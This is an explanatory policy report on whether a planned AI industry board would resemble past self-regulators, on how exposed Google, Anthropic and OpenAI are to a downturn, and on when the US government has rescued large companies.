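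The NASD knew about the practice years before the economists did. In June 1990, members of its Trading Committee discussed the practice and called it an "ethic", but the committee left the matter to a trade association. In 1992, a senior executive wrote a memo about the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads, but the NASD did not investigate. When the study came out, the NASD issued denials and sponsored research to discredit the finding. One of its contracts with an outside economist let it block publication by paying $1,000.

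Market makers held a majority on the committees that ran the NASD's disciplinary process, and its enforcement favored them. The firm quote rule required dealers to trade at the prices they displayed. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought six formal cases under that rule against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included most of the largest firms. In 1995, after learning of the SEC's concern, it brought 13. Meanwhile, it devoted substantial resources to pursuing firms that used an automatic system for small orders, which market makers disliked.

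The NASD also used its control over membership. From 1993 its New York committee, made up largely of people from market-making firms, encouraged close scrutiny of applicants likely to trade heavily through the small-order system. Some applicants waited much longer than usual, and many had to accept limits on using the system that the NASD's own rules did not allow. This probably didn't make the industry much more concentrated, since the SEC oversaw about 8,500 brokers and dealers in 1996. But the NASD did single out newcomers whose methods threatened its leading members, and smaller AI developers fear the same treatment from a board run by their competitors.

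The punishment came from outside the industry. In July 1996 the Department of Justice sued 24 large market makers and settled with them the same day. The settlement required each firm to appoint a compliance officer who would randomly record traders' telephone calls for five years. In August the SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better supervision and to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board. Investors later settled with 37 brokerages for $1.03 billion.

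The case doesn't show that federal supervision is enough. The SEC had supervised the NASD since 1939, and its 1963 study found dealers in this market failing to honour quotes and committees setting wide spreads. Three decades later, it acted only after two economists, several lawsuits and the press had exposed the problem.

FINRA's membership has fallen from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to roughly 3,300. Small brokers often blame the cost of its rules. Mergers, the financial crisis and cheap online trading would also have reduced the number, and these causes are hard to separate.

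### When companies need permission to compete

In June 1933, the National Industrial Recovery Act let American industries write their own codes of "fair competition". A code had the force of law once the president approved it, and companies that followed it were exempt from antitrust law. In return, they had to meet minimum standards for pay and hours and let workers bargain collectively. Industries wrote more than 500 codes in under two years, many of which set minimum prices or limited output. The code for cotton mills limited each mill to running its machines for two 40-hour shifts a week, which is close to a pace agreement backed by law.

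The codes improved some conduct, most clearly by banning most child labour in the industries they covered. Their economic effects were probably harmful, although economists disagree. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian's *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004) uses a model of the economy to attribute about 60 percent of the gap between actual output and its trend during the weak recovery to the codes and the labour policies that followed. High wages cause much of the damage in the model, so the figure doesn't measure the harm from collusion alone. Gauti Eggertsson's *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012) argues that the policies helped the recovery by making people expect prices to stop falling.

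Small companies complained that the largest ones dominated the committees that ran the codes, and in 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow largely agreed. It is hard to say how much the codes kept out new companies, because the codes lasted less than two years and a depression discourages new businesses anyway. The government could prosecute violators but seldom did so effectively, and many companies were ignoring the codes well before the Supreme Court struck the system down in May 1935.

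A regulator run by government officials can also keep new companies out. The president appointed the members of the Civil Aeronautics Board, and the airlines had no vote on it. Between 1950 and 1974, the board turned down all 79 applications from companies that wanted to start a major scheduled airline. Mergers reduced the 16 major airlines of 1938 to about ten by the late 1970s. The board also controlled fares, except on flights within a single state. Passengers flying between Los Angeles and San Francisco on a California airline paid roughly half what regulated airlines charged for similar distances elsewhere.

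After Congress ended these controls in 1978, many new airlines started and average fares fell, but most of the newcomers failed or merged, and four companies now carry most domestic passengers. The board had therefore kept out competitors and raised prices, but it was only one cause of concentration, because large airlines also have natural advantages. Air travel kept getting safer without the limits on competition, because a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, enforced the safety rules.

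Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, show how official recognition can protect companies even without a formal ban on competitors. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers must hold, but counted only those from "nationally recognized" agencies. It recognized Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch from the start, and other regulators then adopted the same category. A new agency needed recognition to attract customers, but it had to be widely used before the SEC would recognize it. The SEC admitted only a few more over the next 25 years, and by 2000 mergers had reduced the group to the original three.

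Congress opened the system in 2006 by replacing the SEC's informal process with formal registration. There are now about ten recognized agencies, but the three largest still account for about 95 percent of outstanding ratings, down from nearly 99 percent in 2007. Recognition probably strengthened an oligopoly that would have existed anyway, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's had led the market long before 1975 and investors value a long record and ratings they can easily compare. The reform's small effect also suggests that a dominant position can outlast the rule that protected it.

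Recognition did not guarantee good work either. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The SEC had little power to discipline the agencies before the 2006 law. More competition might not have helped, because the company that sells a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the quality of the two leaders' ratings fell as Fitch gained market share. AI auditors would face the same temptation to be lenient if developers chose and paid them, even if the board accredited many auditors.

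### Where the planned board would stand

The table compares the cases on the features that seem to matter most. The last row describes the AI board as news outlets reported it in September.

| Body | Who could punish companies | Did companies need its approval? | Conduct or safety | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | The association, which expelled nobody | No | Fewer accidents, no clear gain on pollution | No visible effect |
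| INPO | The NRC and the insurer | In practice, yes | Much better, partly for other reasons | Low for other reasons |
| NASD before 1996 | The NASD and the SEC, both slow to act | Yes | Poor on prices | Obstacles for unwelcome newcomers |
| New Deal codes | The government, seldom effectively | Companies had to obey the codes | Less child labour, higher prices | Complaints from small companies |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | The board itself | Yes | Higher fares, safety mostly a separate matter | No new major airlines |
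| Recognized rating agencies | The SEC, weakly before 2006 | In practice, for many ratings | Poor before 2008 | Very low |
| Planned AI board | Unclear | Not so far | Unknown | Unknown |

These six cases suggest that the power to punish is not enough without information, though they cannot prove it, especially since each is famous for succeeding or failing. The NRC had both, because it inspected plants itself and INPO could alert it to a bad one. The SEC had the power but failed for years to use it. King and Lenox likewise conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

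Outside researchers used public data to expose the problems in both the chemical industry and Nasdaq. They could study emissions because federal law made companies report them, and spreads because Nasdaq displayed its quotes. AI has no comparable public record of how safely each company develops its models. The board's planned rules for reporting incidents could help create one, but only if the board published the reports under the companies' names.

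In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists three features of effective programmes: pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on members, and a forum for changing the rules. The AI board would provide the forum, and accredited auditors might provide the checks. Outside pressure is the weakest of the three, because the board has announced no penalties and no federal agency has power over AI developers comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant. State laws add some pressure, but their fines are tiny for companies of this size.

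As reported, the board would therefore resemble the early Responsible Care more than FINRA. It would probably do little to restrain its founders or shut out anyone else. That could change if customers, insurers or a new law required its approval while the founders still controlled it. The board would then have the NASD's power over newcomers without even the slow supervision that the SEC gave the NASD. When the SEC reformed the NASD, it demanded outsiders on the governing board, independent staff for disciplinary matters and uniform rules for admitting members. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not publicly committed to any of these for their board.

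## Which of the three companies could a downturn bring down?

OpenAI is the most exposed, because it spends more than twice what it earns and depends on investors to cover the difference. Anthropic could probably survive several years of slow growth, although it has promised to spend far more than it has. Google could lose a great deal on AI and still make a large profit. The bailout question therefore mainly concerns OpenAI, Anthropic and the suppliers that have borrowed money to serve them.

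### What each company earns, holds and owes

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the autumn because it was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from investors and the press. For Google, the table uses the 2025 results and February 2026 spending plan of its parent company, Alphabet.

| | Google (Alphabet) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $403 billion in 2025 | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
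| Profit or loss | $132 billion net profit | $567 million operating loss | Operating loss of $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion |
| Cash | $127 billion | $146.6 billion, including unused credit, before its share sale | Not public |
| Debt | $47 billion, long-term | Includes $42 billion of notes arranged with Broadcom | Not public |
| Future spending | $175–185 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 | $895 billion committed, some of it as late as 2045 | $856 billion projected for computing |

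Most of Alphabet's profit comes from advertising. About a third of its 2025 profit would have covered all the cash OpenAI expects to lose this year. Google still wants outside money for AI, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions a plan to raise $80 billion, but Google could build fewer data centres if investors refused. A recession would also reduce its advertising income, so its AI laboratory might face deep cuts even though the company was safe.

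Most of Anthropic's reported losses come from an accounting charge that doesn't use any cash. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, those shares become worth more, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Such charges made up $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). They made up $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

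The operating loss of $567 million is a better measure of the business. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the change mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The donation charge didn't use up cash either.

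Anthropic then went public on the Nasdaq in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion, and later reports put them above $100 billion. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day, even though American share indexes had hit seven-month lows. By early December the company was worth $1.4 trillion, roughly a fifth less than at the first day's close.

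OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. That is about 80 percent above its earlier forecast, and it expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027. Its operating loss for the third quarter was $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, gives a figure of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before.

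Investors have become more cautious about OpenAI. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company later cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December. It has also postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. The major rating agencies have not rated its debt, which makes borrowing expensive.

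OpenAI may still have enough money to last through 2027. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised it $110 billion in February. If they pay in full, that money and the $11 billion would cover the expected cash losses of 2026 and 2027 and leave $36 billion, besides whatever OpenAI already had. But a July presentation projected cash losses of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (described in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If that total still holds, OpenAI will need about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, which it might be unable to raise in a long downturn.

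### Fixed bills and slower growth

AI developers order computing power years ahead, but their customers can leave quickly. About 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic's bills for the 12 months from the end of September come to $69.8 billion, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Some of its contracts require payment even for computing power it doesn't use.

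The following example keeps those bills fixed and varies how fast revenue grows. It starts from annual revenue of $68 billion, the third-quarter rate. Anthropic pays $69.8 billion for computing in the first year and then about $116 billion a year, an even split of the remaining amount due by the end of 2030. Other costs take 30 percent of revenue, roughly their share in the first half of 2026. The company's cash changes by 0.7*R* − *C* each year, where *R* is that year's revenue and *C* is its computing bill.

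| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue in year four | Cash gained or lost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $344 billion | $162 billion gained |
| 25 percent | $166 billion | $75 billion lost |
| 10 percent | $100 billion | $175 billion lost |
| None | $68 billion | $228 billion lost |

Anthropic's September funds and the lower estimate of its share sale add up to about $228 billion. That could last about four years without any growth, even if the company raised no more money and cancelled no contracts. If revenue fell by 20 percent every year, it would last a little over three years.

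This is probably somewhat too optimistic. Part of the $228 billion is a credit line that Anthropic would have to repay, and a fast-growing company would need more computing power than it has already ordered. Some funding could also disappear when growth slows. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. The Broadcom notes let Anthropic put off paying rent for chips, but the debt grows by 9 percent a year. If Anthropic used all $42 billion and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

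OpenAI has much less room for a revenue shortfall. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Together with a cash loss of $40 billion, that implies spending of about $145 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and OpenAI could not cut its spending, the loss would be $75 billion. The $121 billion from this year's investors would then be almost gone by the end of 2027. In October, OpenAI corrected its annualized revenue to about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

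### When a supplier is also an investor

Much of the industry's money circulates between AI developers and the companies that sell them chips or computing power, because those suppliers also invest in the developers. Amazon, for example, is to invest $50 billion of the $110 billion announced in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). OpenAI has in turn agreed to spend $138 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*. That averages about $17 billion a year, so Amazon's investment could cover almost three years of OpenAI's payments to Amazon.

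The deal is a real exchange in which OpenAI gets computing power to serve paying customers and Amazon gets shares that may be worth a lot. Carmakers similarly lend money to people who buy their cars. But Amazon's cloud sales now depend partly on Amazon's own money, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the real demand. If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose a large customer and its investment at the same time.

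### How the losses would spread

If investors stopped funding OpenAI and it began to miss payments, the cloud companies would suffer first. Amazon and Microsoft could cover the gap from their other businesses, although Microsoft's would be large because OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. Oracle would find it much harder because it already spends more cash than it takes in and planned to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares. It has also agreed to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of data centres, most of them unfinished. CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, also depends on outside money.

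Cloud companies with empty data centres would then order fewer chips, and Nvidia would lose sales. Nvidia might also have to pay some of OpenAI's bills, because it has agreed to support the first phase of an OpenAI data centre in Ohio with up to $105 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

A downturn could also hurt lenders. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, could probably repay their bonds from their other profits, but the prices of those bonds could still fall. Weaker borrowers such as Oracle might have to pay much more for new loans.

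Some of the debt comes from private credit, in which investment funds lend directly instead of through banks or public bond markets. For example, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes loans that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company owes about $35 billion, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying rent and the chips lost their value, Broadcom would bear most of the loss and the lenders would bear up to about $6 billion.

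Someone who looked only at Anthropic's own borrowing could miss this debt. Lenders who can't tell who will bear the losses may refuse loans even to healthy companies.

The largest losses would probably come from falling share prices. In March 2026 the eight most valuable American technology companies were worth $22 trillion and made up 36 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. The top eight made up only 15 percent at the peak of the internet bubble in 2000. The whole American stock market was worth more than twice the country's yearly output in March 2026, compared with one and a half times at the 2000 peak. If today's eight fell by 40 percent, they would lose $8.8 trillion and the index would drop about 14 percent, even if every other share kept its price.

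About 60 percent of Americans own shares, often through a pension plan, and they spend less when those shares fall in value. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimates that households cut their yearly spending by about 3.2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A loss of $5 trillion would reduce spending by $160 billion a year, or about half a percent of American output. That alone would not cause a deep recession, but the economy would also lose much of the construction and equipment spending on data centres.

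The Open Markets Institute, which opposes a bailout, argues that a technology company's collapse would not spread through the financial system the way a bank's would. This seems right about the developers themselves. Depositors can withdraw their money from a bank overnight, and when one bank fails, others may lose money they lent to it. OpenAI has no depositors, and its shareholders cannot ask for their money back. The argument is less convincing for private credit, because outsiders know little about who has lent what.

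### Why a crash may not come

Customers are buying far more AI than they did a year ago, which is the best argument against a crash. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. OpenAI's grew by nearly 50 percent in one quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Even after a sharp slowdown, Anthropic could still grow faster than the 25 percent a year in the example.

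Growth may not last, however. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between those quarters. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic will ever make a lasting profit. A new model becomes outdated within months, so its developer has little time to earn back the cost of training it, and open-weight competitors give away models that are only slightly worse.

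The companies could also reduce their bills. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are cancellable or conditional. Its contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Even suppliers with firm contracts may accept less, since a bankrupt customer might pay them nothing. Announced deals have shrunk before, as when Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI became a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

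Renegotiation would help a developer survive, but it would pass part of the loss to suppliers. If Oracle accepted half of what OpenAI owed it, OpenAI might survive, but Oracle might get into trouble.

### One failure or a fall of the whole industry

The damage would depend heavily on why a company failed. If OpenAI collapsed because its customers preferred Claude or Gemini, people would still use as much AI as before. Anthropic and Google would need more computing power, and Oracle could rent them some of the data centres meant for OpenAI. Shareholders would lose a lot, but most of the lenders might be repaid, and Google might even end up better off.

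A fall in demand for AI as a whole would be much more dangerous, because nobody would want the empty data centres. The same would happen if prices fell so far that no developer could pay its bills. OpenAI and Anthropic would then be trying to raise money at the same time, each from investors who had just lost money on the other. Google would lose income as well, since Anthropic has committed to spending about $121 billion on Google's cloud.

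Recent evidence on demand for chips is mixed. In late summer, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that supply met only about 70 percent of demand, which suggests that other customers would quickly take over a failed developer's chips. But by early December, *The Information* was reporting unsold servers and falling rental prices. If that continues, even one developer's failure could leave its suppliers unable to rent out their equipment for enough to repay their loans.

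## When has the US government rescued large companies?

The US government has rescued large companies mostly when officials feared that one failure would cause many others. Financial companies have received help fastest, because the Federal Reserve and other agencies can act without a vote in Congress. Industrial companies have usually had to argue that their collapse would eliminate many jobs or weaken national defence, and the government has let some very large ones go bankrupt. Shareholders often lost heavily even when their company was rescued. Lenders to rescued banks did much better than lenders to rescued carmakers.

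### Open and hidden help

*Overt and Covert Bailouts* (Block, 1992) counts government help as a bailout if it is intended to keep a company in financial distress from failing, even if the company fails anyway. Overt bailouts are the loans, loan guarantees and share purchases that most people think of as bailouts. Covert bailouts include tax breaks, relief from regulations and protection from foreign competitors. *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (Casey and Posner, 2015) puts more weight on payments, including loans and guarantees, to private parties that are short of cash.

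The government has also helped companies covertly, through the tax code. In 1981 Congress let loss-making companies pass on tax deductions they could not use. A loss-making company sold its equipment to a profitable one, which took the deductions and leased the equipment back at a reduced rent. Block reports that Chrysler gained $68.3 million from such deals in three years.

General Motors (GM) later received a far larger tax break. After the government took majority ownership of the company in 2009, the Treasury let GM keep about $45 billion of past losses to deduct from future profits. Tax law normally limits such deductions after a change of ownership. At the 35 percent tax rate of the time, those losses could save GM almost $16 billion, more than the government lost on its investment in the company.

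Antitrust law allows another covert form of rescue. Under the "failing firm" defence, a merger that would normally be illegal can go ahead if one of the companies is close to collapse and has no other buyer that would harm competition less. Taxpayers spend nothing, but customers may pay more later because they have fewer companies to choose from.

The Open Markets Institute sorts the reasons people give for bailouts into importance and worthiness. A company is important if its failure would badly hurt the economy or national security, and worthy if its business is basically sound or it has suffered a shock it could not have foreseen. The insurer AIG was important in 2008 but hardly worthy, because its own bets had ruined it. A small airline that lost its passengers after the 11 September 2001 attacks was worthy but not very important.

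### The companies that got help

The table lists the main rescues since 1970. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and it becomes valuable if the company recovers.

| Rescue | Public support | What the government got back |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed, 1971 | Guarantees for up to $250 million in loans | Fees, and it never had to pay the lenders |
| Chrysler, 1980 | Guarantees for up to $1.5 billion in loans, of which Chrysler used $1.2 billion | Chrysler repaid the loans in 1983 and bought back the warrants for $311 million |
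| Airlines, 2001 | $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in guarantees | Fees and warrants on the guarantees, nothing on the grants |
| AIG, 2008 | Up to $182 billion in loans and share purchases | About $205 billion |
| Banks, 2008–09 | $245 billion in share purchases, besides guarantees and emergency loans | About $275 billion on the shares |
| GM, Chrysler and their finance companies, 2008–09 | About $80 billion in loans and share purchases | About $70 billion |
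| Passenger airlines, 2020–21 | About $54 billion for wages, mostly grants, besides separate loans | The repayable part and about $560 million for warrants |

Lockheed, a major defence contractor, had overspent on a new airliner, the L-1011, and lost $484 million in disputes over military contracts. Then Rolls-Royce, which made the airliner's engines, went bankrupt. *Guidelines for Rescuing Large Failing Firms and Municipalities* (1984), by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the three main arguments for helping Lockheed: its bankruptcy might eliminate 60,000 jobs, disrupt military supplies and leave only two American makers of large airliners.

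The Lockheed bill passed by three votes in the House and one in the Senate. Supporters estimated that national output could fall by $120 million to $475 million. The higher figure was only about 0.04 percent of the American economy, but California would have borne more than half of the loss. Lockheed's banks also restructured $400 million of credit, and airlines that had ordered its plane paid $100 million in advance.

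Chrysler employed 134,000 people, many of them around Detroit, and was the only maker of the army's new M1 tank. It had to accept much harsher terms. Congress required its lenders, workers, suppliers, dealers and local governments to contribute a total of at least $1.43 billion. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust* argues that Chrysler in effect went bankrupt, because its creditors had to accept large losses. That seems fair, and it means the rescue protected the company and many of its jobs much better than it protected the lenders.

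It is also uncertain how many jobs the guarantees saved in the whole economy. Opponents argued that other companies would have used the same capital to expand and hire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979*. This argument is weaker for 1980 because the economy was in recession, when money and workers may stay idle.

In the 2008 financial crisis, the government rescued AIG, which had insured banks against losses on mortgage securities. Its failure would have left those banks with large losses. The Federal Reserve lent AIG money within two days of the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, and the government took almost 80 percent of AIG. AIG's old shareholders lost most of their money, but the banks that had bought its insurance were paid in full. In October, Congress approved up to $700 billion for the wider financial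 system. According to the Open Markets Institute, Citigroup alone received nearly half a trillion dollars in support, more than all federal bailouts before the crisis combined.

GM, Chrysler and Ford then asked for up to $34 billion. In *Auto Industry*, Dodaro (2008) testified to the Senate for GAO that the three companies and their suppliers employed about 730,000 people, and that a collapse would spread to other industries. Ford wanted only a credit line in case things got worse, but it supported help for its rivals because it shared many suppliers with them.

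The Senate blocked a bill to rescue automakers in December 2008, but about a week later President Bush lent GM and Chrysler money from the bank rescue fund. By March 2009 the Treasury had set aside about $36 billion for the industry, citing a risk to the whole economy, according to GAO's later report *Auto Industry*. A vote in Congress against a bailout may therefore not be final if the president controls money that Congress approved for something else.

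The Obama administration took GM and Chrysler through bankruptcy within weeks. Their old shareholders lost everything. Chrysler's main lenders got 29 cents on the dollar, and GM's bondholders received a minority of the new company's shares. A health fund for retired workers received large stakes in both companies, which some lenders considered unfair.

The airlines had the best claim to be innocent victims, first of the 2001 attacks and then of the pandemic, although most major airlines had been struggling for years before 2001, according to the Open Markets Institute. In the decade before 2020, the industry spent 96 percent of its free cash flow on dividends and share buybacks. Delta, Northwest, United and US Airways still went bankrupt within four years of the 2001 rescue. Of all these rescues, the 2020 package was the most generous to shareholders, who kept nearly all of their shares,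 though airlines had to keep paying their workers.

### The companies that did not

Penn Central, then the country's largest transport company, asked for emergency help in May 1970. The Nixon administration considered a $200 million loan guarantee from the Defense Department and a larger programme for all railways. Critics objected to using public money, and defence funds in particular, to save a private company's creditors. Neither plan went ahead, and Penn Central filed for bankruptcy in June.

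The government still spent heavily on Penn Central's rail service after refusing the company a $200 million guarantee. The trains had to keep running, so Congress created a new company, Conrail, to take over the lines of Penn Central and several other bankrupt railways. GAO put the total support at about $7 billion by 1984, 35 times the refused guarantee. The government later sold Conrail for roughly $1.9 billion. These figures don't prove that refusing was a mistake, because Penn Central was losing money so fast that the guarantee probably would not have saved it. But the case shows that the government may pay to keep a service going after it lets the company fail.

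The government also refused to help the securities firm Drexel Burnham Lambert in 1990 and the airlines in 1991. Block quotes the Federal Aviation Administration's view that direct aid "would probably do more harm than good to the competitive process". After Drexel failed, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan indicated that the authorities would probably let even the largest securities firms fail. In 2008 the Federal Reserve helped save one of them, Bear Stearns. Officials' statements about bailouts in calm times are therefore a poor guide to how their successors will act in a crisis.

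WorldCom is the most important case of a very large company that the government did not rescue. It ran long-distance telephone and internet networks, and its bankruptcy in July 2002, with $107 billion in assets, was the largest in American history until Lehman Brothers'. The telecoms industry had borrowed heavily to build networks before it had enough customers to pay for them. The industry's crash erased about $2 trillion in share value and roughly half a million jobs.

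WorldCom had committed an accounting fraud of about $11 billion, which made it hard to argue that the company deserved a rescue. But bankruptcy was probably acceptable mainly because the networks kept working. Customers could still make calls, and competitors had plenty of spare capacity. WorldCom left bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI. Its bondholders got about 36 cents on the dollar, and its old shareholders got nothing.

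The airline loan guarantees of 2001 show that a government can help an industry while turning down many of its companies. Congress left the decisions on applications to a board with members from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Transportation Department. The board approved fewer than half of the sixteen airlines that applied and used less than a fifth of the $10 billion available.

The board rejected United Airlines' request for a $1.8 billion guarantee in December 2002 because it did not believe in the company's business plan. United filed for bankruptcy five days later. In 2004 the board turned United down again, this time because the airline could probably recover without help. United got a private loan of $3 billion and left bankruptcy in 2006. But it had handed its pension plans to the federal pension insurer, which took on about $6.6 billion of what United owed its workers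 and retirees.

The government's refusal to rescue Lehman Brothers is the hardest to explain. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to absorb up to about $30 billion of losses so that JPMorgan Chase would buy Bear Stearns. In September it let Lehman, a larger investment bank, go bankrupt. Officials later said that Lehman had too little good collateral for the Fed to lend to it legally. The economist Laurence Ball concludes in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that Lehman had enough collateral and that politics influenced the decision. The Open Markets Institute blames the decision on public anger over the earlier rescues, including those of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

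The government's most recent refusal, of Spirit Airlines, was almost accidental. The low-cost carrier had filed for bankruptcy twice since 2024 and sought $500 million from the Trump administration, according to Michigan Public's *Spirit Airlines ceases operations after escalating financial struggles* (2026). President Trump wanted to help and pointed to 14,000 jobs in danger, according to The Daily Beast's *Spirit Airlines Facing Collapse as $500 Million Trump Deal Falls Apart*. The government asked for warrants worth 90 percent of the company.

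Bloomberg Government's *Some Spirit Lenders Balk as US Rescue Talks Hit Impasse* (2026) reported that a group of lenders resisted the rescue because its terms would probably have greatly reduced what Spirit owed them. Fox Business' *Spirit Airlines to cease operations after federal government bailout fails to materialize* (2026) reported that the administration was also divided over whether and how to pay. Spirit stopped flying on 2 May. A rescue can therefore fail even when the president favours it, if the lenders expect to recover more in bankruptcy.

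### Did taxpayers make a profit?

By the figures in the table, the government made money on AIG and on its bank shares. This is a misleading way to measure the cost, because it leaves out the risk that taxpayers took. Suppose the government guarantees a $1 billion loan to a company that has a one in four chance of failing, and that lenders would recover half of their money if it did. The expected cost is

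0.25 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $125 million.

If the company pays a fee of 1 percent a year for three years, the government receives $30 million. It has then given the company help worth about $95 million, even if the company survives and repays in full. A private guarantor would charge still more because companies tend to fail in recessions, when losses hurt most.

Block's later article, *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, also warns that adding up the dollars the government authorized or paid out does not measure the true cost. In *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), the financial economist Deborah Lucas accounted for risk and estimated that the American rescues of the 2008 crisis had a direct cost of about $500 billion, more than half of it for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lenders that had lent to financial companies without collateral gained the most.

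### What makes a rescue likely

These cases are too few to give reliable odds of a rescue, and they leave out companies that never asked for help, but they still rule out some simple explanations.

**Size** alone explains little about which companies the government rescues. It did not rescue WorldCom or Lehman, two of the largest companies ever to go bankrupt, but it did rescue Lockheed, with a guarantee worth only about $1.9 billion in today's money. A large company is more likely to have many lenders and suppliers that depend on it, but WorldCom's failure hurt thousands of investors without stopping the financial system.

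**Contagion**, the danger that one failure will cause others, seems to be the best predictor of a rescue. It was the main argument for saving AIG and the banks, and an important one for the carmakers. In March 2023, fear of contagion led regulators to protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit, within two days of seizing the bank. Lehman is the main exception, but the panic after its bankruptcy made officials much less willing to refuse the next company.

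The government can also fight contagion without saving the company that started it. When Penn Central could not repay its short-term debt in 1970, the Federal Reserve made it easier for banks to lend to other companies that relied on short-term debt markets. The Silicon Valley Bank rescue protected depositors but not the bank's shareholders or bondholders.

**Jobs** help a company's case for a rescue most when they are concentrated in a few places and the economy is already weak. Both were true of the carmakers. United, with about 80,000 employees, still failed to get a guarantee, probably because its planes were likely to keep flying in bankruptcy. By contrast, most of the people GAO interviewed about Chrysler's position in 1979 believed that drivers would stop buying cars from a bankrupt company that might not honour its warranties, and that Chrysler would have had to close.

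The **defence** argument was probably decisive for Lockheed, given the narrow votes, and it helped Chrysler. It did little for Penn Central, because many members of Congress did not accept that a railway's debts were a military matter. The argument seems to work when the armed forces need something that only the company can supply soon enough.

Regulators have money or lending powers ready for rescuing banks. An industrial company usually needs a new law, which takes months and exposes the company to public anger, unless officials can find an existing fund, as they did for the carmakers. GAO (1984) contrasted Congress's open debate over Chrysler with the rescue of Continental Illinois, a large bank that regulators reportedly saved behind closed doors.

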